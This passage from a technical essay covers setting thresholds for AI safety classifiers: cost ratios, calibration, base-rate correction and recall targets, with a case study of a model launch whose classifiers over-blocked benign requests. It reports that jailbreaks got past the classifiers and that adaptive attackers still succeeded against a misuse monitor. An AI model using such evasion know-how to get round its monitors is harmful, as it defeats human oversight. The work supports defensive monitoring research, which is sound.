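so what counts is the difference that flagging makes. If a blocked attacker would find the same instructions in a search engine a minute later, $C_{TP}$ is nearly as high as $C_{FN}$, and the threshold should go up. The operator also has to measure all four costs from the same starting point. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset for failing to do this: its cost table charges a bank for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. In moderation, an operator who counts every blocked attack as a gain of 99 and every missed one as a loss of 99 has doubled the weight of harm without meaning to.

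The best argument for the rule is that it controls how many false flags the operator accepts for each additional catch, which a budget does not. With accurate probabilities and a threshold of 0.01, messages right at the threshold yield one catch for every 99 false flags, which is the rate the operator agreed to. Among the detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, PromptShield on the 8B Llama model would produce about 15 false flags per catch at an FPR of 0.1%, and PromptGuard about 106, again on a service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million. A budget of 0.1% treats the two detectors alike, but an operator who accepts at most 99 false flags per catch should run PromptShield and would do better to flag nothing than to run PromptGuard at that setting. Neither detector should move to an FPR of 1%, where each additional catch would bring far more than 99 false flags.

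The same reasoning sets the thresholds when there are more than two actions. Suppose a reviewer who never errs can check a message for a tenth of the cost of a false refusal. Review then has a lower expected cost than allowing the message when $p$ is above $0.1/99$, or about 0.001, and a lower expected cost than refusing it when $p$ is below 0.9.

### From scores to probabilities

The rule fails if the score only ranks messages. *To do or not to do* (2021), on cost-sensitive decisions in business, requires calibrated probabilities to use the threshold. Neural networks often don't produce them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much too confident. They suggest this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can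 reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

Score calibration corrects this after training. The developer keeps the classifier unchanged and fits a function from its raw scores to probabilities, using labelled examples that were not in its training data. Three methods are common.

Platt scaling works on the logit $z$, which for a two-label guard model is the difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

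$$q = \sigma(az+b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The developer chooses the pair that minimizes the negative log-likelihood over the labelled examples,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. This loss punishes confident mistakes. A benign item with $q=0.6$ adds 0.9 to the sum and one with $q=0.99$ adds 4.6.

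Temperature scaling fits a single number $T$ by minimizing the same loss and uses $q=\sigma(z/T)$. It is Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, so a score of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5. The *ShieldGemma* formula uses the same constant $T$ to pull scores toward 0.5. The invented values below show the difference.

| Raw score | Logit $z$ | Temperature scaling, $T=2$ | Platt scaling, $a=0.5$, $b=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
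| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.993 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Temperature scaling can correct a classifier whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, but not one that consistently overestimates the probability of harm. Correcting that requires shifting all scores in the same direction, which the offset $b$ does.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the labels, without assuming a particular curve. The procedure sorts the items by score and uses each item's label (0 or 1) as its first estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one up the scale, it merges the two and replaces them with the average label of all the items they cover, repeating until no such pair is left. In order of rising score, the eight items from the earlier example have labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The benign item at 0.70 is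 out of order, so it first merges with the harmful one at 0.60, giving 0.5, and then with the harmful one at 0.35, giving 0.67. The final estimates are 0 for scores up to 0.20, 0.67 for scores from 0.35 to 0.70, and 1 for scores of 0.90 and above. Three benign items are weak evidence for a probability of exactly 0. An operator with a threshold of 0.01 depends on the low end of the step function, where a handful of harmful examples determines each step.

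Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. For one 110-layer image network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. For a classifier of news articles, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%, and isotonic regression lowered it to 5.5%. A method with thousands of parameters overfitted and raised the image network's ECE to 25.5%. The comparison assumed that the tuning and test data came from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which calibration got worse when the distribution shifted.

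### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram shows whether the fit worked. The developer sorts labelled items into bins by score and plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. With perfect calibration the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. The diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, which matters near a threshold of 0.01. A bin of a thousand items there would contain about ten harmful ones, give or take three, so the developer could hardly tell a harm rate of 0.7% from one of 1.3%.

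The ECE summarizes the diagram in one number. For a harm score, the version to use measures the gap between each bin's average score and the fraction of its examples that are harmful, instead of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between score and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

If an item's true probability of harm is $p$ and the classifier gives it a score of $s$, its expected contribution to the Brier score is $(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $s=p$. A classifier therefore can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating a risk. The Brier score also measures how well the classifier separates harmful from benign items, which the ECE does not. A classifier that gives every item the base rate as its score has an ECE of zero, even though its scores can't be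 used to tell harmful items from benign ones.

The ECE and the Brier score can both mislead when nearly everything is benign. With the strict threshold on the service with one million exchanges, the software flags about 1,080 exchanges, of which 80 are harmful. If the flagged exchanges all score 0.9 and the rest score close to 0, the flagged scores are 83 percentage points too high, since only 7.4% of those exchanges are harmful. But flagged exchanges make up only 0.1% of the traffic, so this gap adds less than 0.001 to the ECE. The ECE looks excellent because it is mostly an average over exchanges that score far below the threshold. The Brier score is about 0.0008, while a classifier that scored everything 0 and caught nothing would get a better score, 0.0001. Neither number helps to choose a threshold here. The operator should look instead at the gap between the scores and the actual rate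 of harm among exchanges that score near the threshold.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Calibration can improve a detector's probabilities without improving its detection. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(s) \ge g(\theta)$ exactly when $s \ge \theta$, so a threshold of $g(\theta)$ on the new scores flags the same messages as $\theta$ did on the old ones, and the ROC curve stays the same. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. A detector that misses a third of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% will still miss them at that FPR after either kind of scaling. However, the operator can now read a score of 0.01 as an estimated 1% probability that a message is an attack.

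Isotonic regression is a partial exception because its flat steps create ties. In the example, items that scored 0.35, 0.60 and 0.70 now all score 0.67, so the operator can no longer flag one without the others. With ties counted as half, the AUROC on those eight items rises from 0.875 to 0.94, but only because the method was fitted to their labels.

### Correcting for the base rate

Calibrated scores are right for one base rate, that of the examples used to fit them. Those examples are often half harmful, since a random sample of live traffic would contain too few harmful items to learn from. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message with score $s$ is harmful are

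$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s \mid \text{benign})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right is a likelihood ratio, as in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and does not depend on the base rate. Moving from an old base rate $\pi_0$ to a new one $\pi_1$ therefore changes only the second factor:

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

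Elkan proves an equivalent formula. Suppose a message scores 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, from a classifier calibrated on a set in which half the messages are harmful, so the odds of harm in that set are 1 to 1. If one live message in 10,000 is harmful, the live odds are 1 to 9,999, so the message's corrected odds are 99 to 9,999 and its probability of harm is about 0.0098. An operator who considers a miss 99 times worse than a false flag should let the message through, because this probability is just below the threshold of 0.01.

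The correction can also be applied to the threshold. The last column gives the score, on the half-harmful set's scale, at which the live probability reaches 0.01.

| Live base rate | Live probability when the score is 0.99 | Threshold on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 8% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 0.01% | 0.0098 | 0.9902 |
| 0.001% | 0.00099 | 0.9990 |

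The first and last rows have the same costs and the same classifier, but their thresholds are at opposite ends of the scale. A tenfold error in the base rate has the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost ratio, so an operator who estimates costs carefully but guesses the base rate gains little. Live base rates also change over time.

The formula holds only if the two populations differ in base rate alone. Elkan assumes that harmful messages look the same in both, and that benign messages do too. This is a strong assumption when the benign half of the test set comes from a curated benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged hard negatives about three times as often as ordinary benign runs, and adjusting the odds would not remove that difference.

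### Searching for the cheapest threshold

An operator who doubts the probabilities can keep the costs and drop the formula. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the alternative, which is to try every threshold on labelled validation data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Per message, the expected cost on live traffic is

$$C_{FP}\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(\theta) + C_{FN}\,\pi\,\bigl(1-\text{TPR}(\theta)\bigr)$$

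This needs no calibrated scores, though it still needs the base rate and enough harmful examples to estimate the TPR.

The threshold given by the formula can differ from the one that minimizes cost on validation data. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) treated wrongly flagging an edit as a worse error than missing vandalism. If the first error counts 30 times as much as the second, the formula puts the threshold at 30/31, or about 0.97. The threshold that minimized cost on validation data was consistently higher than the formula's. For ratios above 30 it was 1, which made the classifier useless at those ratios. Presumably the highest scores overstated the chance of vandalism.

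Google DeepMind used a search of this kind for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this work informed the probes Google has since deployed. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the test scores but not the threshold.

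With those two datasets, the threshold minimizes $10\times\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}$. It looks as if a false flag counted for ten times as much as a miss. But these are weights on rates, and benign messages far outnumber harmful ones. Setting the weights equal to the terms of the expected cost gives

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-\pi}{10\,\pi}$$

One missed attack counts as much as about ten false flags at a base rate of 1%, and as much as about 1,000 at 0.01%. Kramár and colleagues give rarity as one reason for the weights, although they call "true negatives" rare where they evidently mean attacks.

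They did not derive the weights from an estimate of harm. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which implies a cost ratio one fifth as large, and they changed it after seeing how many attacks got through. The results below are for the probe they selected for further experiments.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short benign coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
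| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI red-teamer missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Part of the difference may come from the choice of probe, since they also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs. They had also tried hard limits on the FPR, but found them confusing because the metric jumped at the limit.

A threshold chosen by weighted search may work poorly on prompts that differ from the validation data. Another of Kramár and colleagues' probes, with a threshold set in the same way on short prompts, flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts in testing but 82% of benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe they selected flagged 1.2% of the long ones. They also built a cascade with two thresholds, which uses the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the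 rest, about 8% of cases, to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Three threshold rules compared

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, October 2026) tests how far an operator can trust a score presented as a probability. System One models return a decision score between 0 and 1 instead of text, and their developers advertise the scores as calibrated. The paper compares these models with some conventional baselines on six datasets, four for moderation and safety and two for filtering search results.

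Messoudi and Mansar set a limit on the false omission rate, which is the share of harmful items among those the classifier lets through:

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{FN}{FN+TN}$$

The false omission rate (FOR) is the number of harmful items the classifier misses divided by all the items it labels harmless, whereas the false-negative rate divides the same misses by all harmful items. One study compared three ways of keeping the FOR below a target $\alpha$.

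The naive rule sets the threshold equal to $\alpha$. If the scores are calibrated, this keeps the false omission rate (FOR) below $\alpha$, because every item let through has a probability of harm below $\alpha$, so the average probability is also below $\alpha$. The empirical rule uses the threshold that flags the fewest benign items while keeping the FOR on the tuning set at or below $\alpha$.

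The remaining rule is Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure by Angelopoulos and colleagues that adds a safety margin for the size of the tuning set. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the tuning set, the operator fixes a list of candidate thresholds, starting with the strictest, and a tolerated chance of error $\delta$, here 10%.
2. For each candidate, the operator counts the tuning items that score below it, $N$, and the harmful ones among them, $K$.
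3. The operator calculates how likely it would be to find $K$ or fewer harmful items if the true share were exactly $\alpha$:
$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$
4. If this probability is at most $\delta$, the candidate passes and the operator moves to the next. At the first failure the test stops.
5. The operator uses the passing threshold that lets the most items through. If none passes, the software flags everything.

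With a target false omission rate (FOR) of 5%, a candidate threshold passes if at least 45 items fall below it and none is harmful, since $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.10. If one is harmful, at least 77 items are needed. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a threshold whose true FOR exceeds the target, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

Messoudi and Mansar ran the rules on 47 model-dataset pairs at six targets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

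| Rule | Settings with a measurable FOR | Share of those above target | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the target | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Best empirical value | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn-then-Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The naive rule's failures show that many of the scores were not probabilities. With a 15% target on the moderation dataset Aegis, where 67% of items were harmful, 61% of the items that a model called Span-01 let through were harmful. The empirical rule has no margin, so its threshold often sits right at the limit and exceeds it about half the time, usually by a little. Learn-then-Test is reliable but often returns no threshold. At the 5% target, it found one in only 10 of 47 cases. The shares in the table also cover different settings, and Learn-then-Test presumably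 found thresholds in the easier ones.

The comparison gives reason to distrust the probabilities a model reports, but it is a weaker test of the cost-based rule. A cost-based threshold caps the estimated probability of harm for the riskiest message let through, whereas the false omission rate (FOR) is the harmful share of all messages let through. On the WildGuardMix dataset, a model called Jev with its threshold set to its 15% target accepted 69% of benign items, and 3.3% of the items it let through were harmful. Learn-then-Test accepted 97% of benign items, with a FOR of 12.8%. Which is better depends on the costs of blocking benign items and letting harmful ones through, which the FOR does not include.

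Targets like these also make no sense for rare harm, because when one message in 10,000 is harmful, an operator who flags nothing has an FOR of 0.01%. On the service with one million exchanges, the strict threshold misses 20 harmful exchanges among the roughly 999,000 it leaves unflagged, an FOR of 0.002%. To certify that figure at the same $\delta$, the operator would need about 115,000 labelled messages from below the threshold, none of them harmful. The test needs far fewer labelled messages for false positives, since 2,302 benign messages with no flags would certify an FPR below 0.1%. In both cases the guarantee covers only traffic from the same distribution as the tuning set, as Messoudi and Mansar acknowledge, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt.

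### Costs that nobody can state

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the cost ratio for rare and severe harm. For example, nobody can say how many wrongly refused chemistry students would be as bad as one answer that helps somebody make a nerve agent, so any precise figure would be invented.

An operator who doesn't state how many times worse a miss is than a false flag still implies a ratio by choosing a threshold. On calibrated scores, a threshold $t$ is optimal for a ratio of $(1-t)/t$, so 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad and 0.01 treats a miss as 99 times worse. Without calibrated scores, error counts give a range for the ratio. On the service with one million exchanges, the strict threshold produces 12.5 false flags per catch, and moving to the loose one adds 600 for each further catch. Someone who chooses the strict threshold over both the loose one and flagging nothing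 behaves as if a miss were between 12.5 and 600 times worse than a false flag. If the classifier guards against mass-casualty weapons, a reviewer can reject that range as absurdly low, and an operator who had no ratio in mind may also recognize that it is wrong.

A rough estimate of the cost ratio of misses to false alarms is often enough. At a base rate of 0.01%, with scores calibrated on data that is half harmful, a ratio of 50 gives a threshold of 0.995 and a ratio of 200 gives 0.980. If few messages score between those thresholds, the choice of ratio hardly affects which messages are flagged.

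For catastrophic harm, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false positive is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to set a threshold from costs. At a ratio of one million, the threshold is one in a million, while the average message on the service already has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The rule would then flag every message except those whose classifier scores are at least 100 times as likely in benign traffic as in harmful traffic. Averaging partly addresses this problem, because $C_{FN}$ is the average cost of all misses and most misses cause no harm. But calculating that average requires a guess at the chance that a given answer contributes to a catastrophe, so $C_{FN}$ remains uncertain.

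The rule also assumes that costs add up message by message, which is doubtful for both kinds of error. Users may tolerate an occasional refusal but leave after the tenth, so 1,000 false flags concentrated on a few chemists can do more damage than 1,000 spread across all users. An attacker who sends twenty versions of the same request may need only one answer, so catching the other nineteen does little good. When costs don't add up this way, an operator can set the threshold by a budget or a required detection rate, then compute the implied cost ratio as a check.

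## Setting the threshold by a required detection rate

An operator guarding against a catastrophe may care most about missed attacks. The operator can then choose what share of known harmful items the classifier must catch, set the threshold to achieve that share, and accept the resulting false flags.

The argument for requiring a detection rate is that missing a harmful query can be far worse than refusing a harmless one. A wrongly refused user can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but the operator can't take back an answer that helps somebody release a pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reason for launching the model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A detection target directly limits missed harmful queries, whereas a false-positive budget limits only wrongful refusals. Unlike the cost-based rule, a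 detection target also doesn't require a cost ratio, which nobody can state for a catastrophe.

### The quantile rule on harmful data

For a required recall $r$, the threshold is the $(1-r)$ quantile of the scores on harmful data:

$$\theta = q_{1-r}\bigl(f(x) : x \text{ harmful}\bigr)$$

An operator who wants 95% recall on 200 harmful examples can miss ten of them. The operator sorts the examples by score and sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that the classifier flags the other 190. This calculation uses no benign examples, so it doesn't control the false positive rate. The rule suits the first stage of a cascade, where Cunningham and colleagues used it, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

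The resulting FPR can be very high. The hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and equal variance in its benign and harmful scores caught half of all harmful items at an FPR of 1%. The table shows how false positives increase as the required detection rate rises, using the same detector on the service with 100 harmful exchanges among a million.

| Required recall | FPR | Benign exchanges flagged per day | Extra false flags per additional catch, compared with the row above |
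|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9% | 69,000 | |
| 90% | 14.8% | 148,000 | 8,000 |
| 95% | 24.8% | 248,000 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 50.0% | 500,000 | 63,000 |

At 95% recall, the detector flags a quarter of all harmless traffic. A harmless message is about three times as likely as a harmful one to score right at that threshold, so the operator is blocking messages whose scores suggest they are harmless. That can still be rational if a miss is bad enough. An operator who moves from 95% to 99% recall acts as if missing a harmful message were at least 63,000 times worse than flagging a harmless one. That ratio is modest when the harm is a mass-casualty weapon, but absurdly high when it is rude language.

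A better classifier can reach the same required recall at a much lower FPR. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, PromptShield on the 8B Llama model reached nearly 95% recall at an FPR of 1%. The best classifier also depends on whether the threshold is set by a required recall or an FPR budget. Of the three invented detectors with equal AUROC, the one with tightly clustered harmful scores was the worst at an FPR of 1%, but it reaches 95% recall at an FPR of 15%, compared with 35% for the one with widely spread scores. Requiring a high recall penalizes a detector for the few harmful items that score very low, whereas a tight FPR budget doesn't.

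### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists another classifier for work on developing frontier AI models. When a classifier flags a request in a Claude app, the app sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default.

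In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. According to the system card, the company prioritized robustness and coverage over precision so it could launch sooner. This choice follows the reasoning behind this method, but neither document gives a required detection rate or a threshold, and there is no evidence that Anthropic applied the quantile rule.

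The 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions flagged, not a false-positive rate, and it doesn't show that most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers were much stricter. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more topics.

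Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 made this strictness easier to justify, because an answer from a slightly weaker model is much better for most users than a refusal. Developers whose requests were simply blocked didn't get that benefit unless they set up a fallback themselves.

Complaints came quickly. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, who wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another security researcher, Matt Suiche, reported that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions sent to Opus 4.8 as "sometimes comically" broad. These anecdotes don't show how often such problems occurred, but they are consistent with what Anthropic had said to expect.

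Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the strictness as a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip through. The margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, malware, stealing data | block |
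| High-risk dual use | developing exploits, penetration testing | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging, secure coding, log analysis | allow, apart from errors within the margin |

Under these categories, blocking a request for secure code is a plain false positive, but blocking a scan of a public system may be deliberate. A recall target is therefore incomplete until the operator says which categories count as harmful. Catching 95% of prohibited requests is much less demanding than catching 95% of everything down to low-risk dual use, and it leads to a higher threshold.

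### What published detection rates measure

Developers rarely have many real attacks to test on, so they usually measure detection rates on substitutes. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports a detection rate of 94.8% with no false positives for a classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA had spent a year attacking Claude and listing the signs of a worrying conversation, and Anthropic trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts based on that list. The result shows that the classifier learned the list, but not how many real attackers would write prompts that match it. Zero false positives also means little without the number of benign prompts tested.

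Fable 5's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes (99.3%), according to the Anthropic system card. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers work in two stages, like Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The model worked openly toward an exploit, so the benchmark tests whether the classifiers recognize an undisguised attack.

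The detection rate also depends on whether it is measured per episode or per turn. The classifiers took 27 turns on average to flag an episode, in runs of up to 300 turns, so the per-turn rate could be much lower than the 99.3% per-episode rate. This may not be a serious weakness, since the early turns of such a task may consist of reading code. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations in a mode that blocked flagged responses outright.

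*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) measures a monitor's detection rate against another classifier's verdicts instead of true labels. Right after Claude responds in a conversation, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

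Those figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which makes its own mistakes. Suppose that 100 conversations are truly harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. A monitor that flags 78 of the 100 flagged conversations has caught between 58 and 78 harmful ones. It may also have caught any number of the 20 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

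Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it evidently catches some misuse that the stronger classifier it is measured against misses. If that classifier also decided which conversations counted as benign, some of the 1% counted as false positives were correctly flagged. Errors that the two share don't show up in the comparison. They may well share some, because Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by another Claude model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

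Business Today explains that the monitor only flags conversations for later review and doesn't block anything, which changes how much recall it needs. According to 凤凰网, software groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. If flags were independent, an account with five harmful conversations would get at least two flags 99% of the time at a recall of 78%, while an account with five harmless ones would do so only 0.1% of the time. Real flags are not independent, because wording that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, and a toxicologist may be flagged every day. Even so, an operator looking for repeated misuse can set the required detection rate per account and accept a lower rate per conversation, unless a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

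### Known attacks and new ones

Three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One of Anthropic's partners had also tried harmful single-turn requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These were good results against the attacks that testers tried, which did not include the one Amazon found.

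How much that bypass counts against the classifiers depends on the definition of harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It therefore classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak, which reached requests within the safety margin but not the behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. By this reasoning the margin worked, because an attack that slightly lowers a request's score lets through only requests near the threshold, which are mostly harmless. That holds for small shifts in score, but a jailbreak that makes a request for ransomware look like a request for a recipe lowers the score enough to pass, however wide the margin is.

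Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on the technique Anthropic trained the classifier to block, so it can't be used to estimate recall on new techniques. Detection varies widely between attack families.

Attackers also adapt to the classifier. 凤凰网 reports a test in which Anthropic used self-assessment to block responses in real time, and the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees a block learns which wording caused it and can try again. In the offline comparison, where nobody was adjusting their wording, the same self-assessment monitor agreed with the stronger classifier on 78% of flagged conversations.

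In a more encouraging experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the monitor's training data. According to 凤凰网, recall on the omitted harms hardly fell, staying at 80% to 90% or more for fraud. The ability to detect unfamiliar harms also seems to improve with model size. Across four sizes, recall at an FPR of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. However, the experiment did not involve fraudsters trying to hide their fraud, which is a different problem from recognizing a new kind of harm.

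### How many harmful examples a target needs

Even if future attacks resembled the known ones exactly, a small harmful set would leave the recall uncertain.

| Harmful examples | Caught | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.3% |

With 20 examples, the operator can't tell a classifier that misses one attack in four from one that misses almost none. The ExploitBench result has a narrower interval, about 98% to 99.8%, but this understates the uncertainty because the 410 episodes repeat the same 41 vulnerabilities. Ten attempts at one vulnerability provide less information than single attempts at ten different ones.

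Like the empirical rule that Messoudi and Mansar tested, the quantile rule leaves no safety margin. If the operator with 200 examples sets the threshold at the eleventh lowest score, there is a 58% chance that the true recall is below 95%. To reduce that chance below 10%, the operator has to use the sixth lowest score, which leaves only five examples below the threshold and gives a measured recall of 97.5%. For the equal-variance detector, this change alone would raise the FPR from about 25% to 36%.

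Very high targets soon become impossible to verify. Learn-then-Test requires 45 harmful examples to certify a recall of 95%, and 2,302 to certify 99.9%, even if the classifier catches every one. A developer can write or generate thousands of prompts about nerve agents, but the certificate covers only prompts produced in that way. Few, if any, developers have 2,302 independent examples from people actually trying to make a nerve agent.

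### Relaxing a strict launch

The reply to complaints about false flags is that the operator can loosen a strict threshold after launch, but can't withdraw an answer that an attacker has already copied. False flags also leave evidence, since users complain and the operator can label a sample of the flagged requests and retrain the classifier, while misses mostly leave none. Anthropic adds that narrowing the biology classifier before the launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. On that view, the alternative for early users who met false flags was having no access to the model.

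This reply requires users to know when a classifier has stopped them, because a user who gets a weaker answer without a notice can't report a false flag. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development from affected users. After criticism, it apologized and made them visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined these classifiers.

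The biology safeguards are an example of how a classifier can be relaxed. On August 7, 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which was Claude Opus 5 at the time of the update.

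Raising the threshold alone would have been a poor way to get the same result. With the equal-variance detector, cutting false flags by 85% this way would lower recall from 95% to 71%. Making the same cut while keeping recall at 95% would require a better detector, with an AUROC of about 0.99. Anthropic both retrained its classifier and narrowed what it should block, so the 85% reduction reflects both better discrimination and a changed definition of harm. The company states that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the relaxation reduced recall.

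An absence of disasters would not show that a strict setting is excessive, because a few quiet months are likely even with a weaker classifier. If one dangerous attempt arrives each month, a classifier with 80% recall has a 64% chance of going two months without a miss, compared with 98% for a classifier with 99% recall. To relax the setting safely, an operator needs to compare the old and new classifiers on fresh attacks from red-teamers.

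In cybersecurity, Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its restrictions. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags harmless coding and debugging more often than the original did. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, but it also chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. Operators who promise to relax a particular model's thresholds as evidence comes in may release its successor before they do so.

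## Whether guard models' scores behave like probabilities

The cost-based rule compares a score with a probability such as 0.01, so it works only if messages scored 0.01 are harmful about 1% of the time. To meet a false-positive budget or a required detection rate, the operator instead takes the threshold from the scores of known examples, so the scores only have to rank harmful messages above benign ones and take enough distinct values near the threshold. Suppose a guard model gives 3% of benign messages a score of exactly 1. The operator can flag all of those messages or none, so no threshold produces a false-positive rate of 1%. Rescaling can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it can't separate messages with the same score.

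### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

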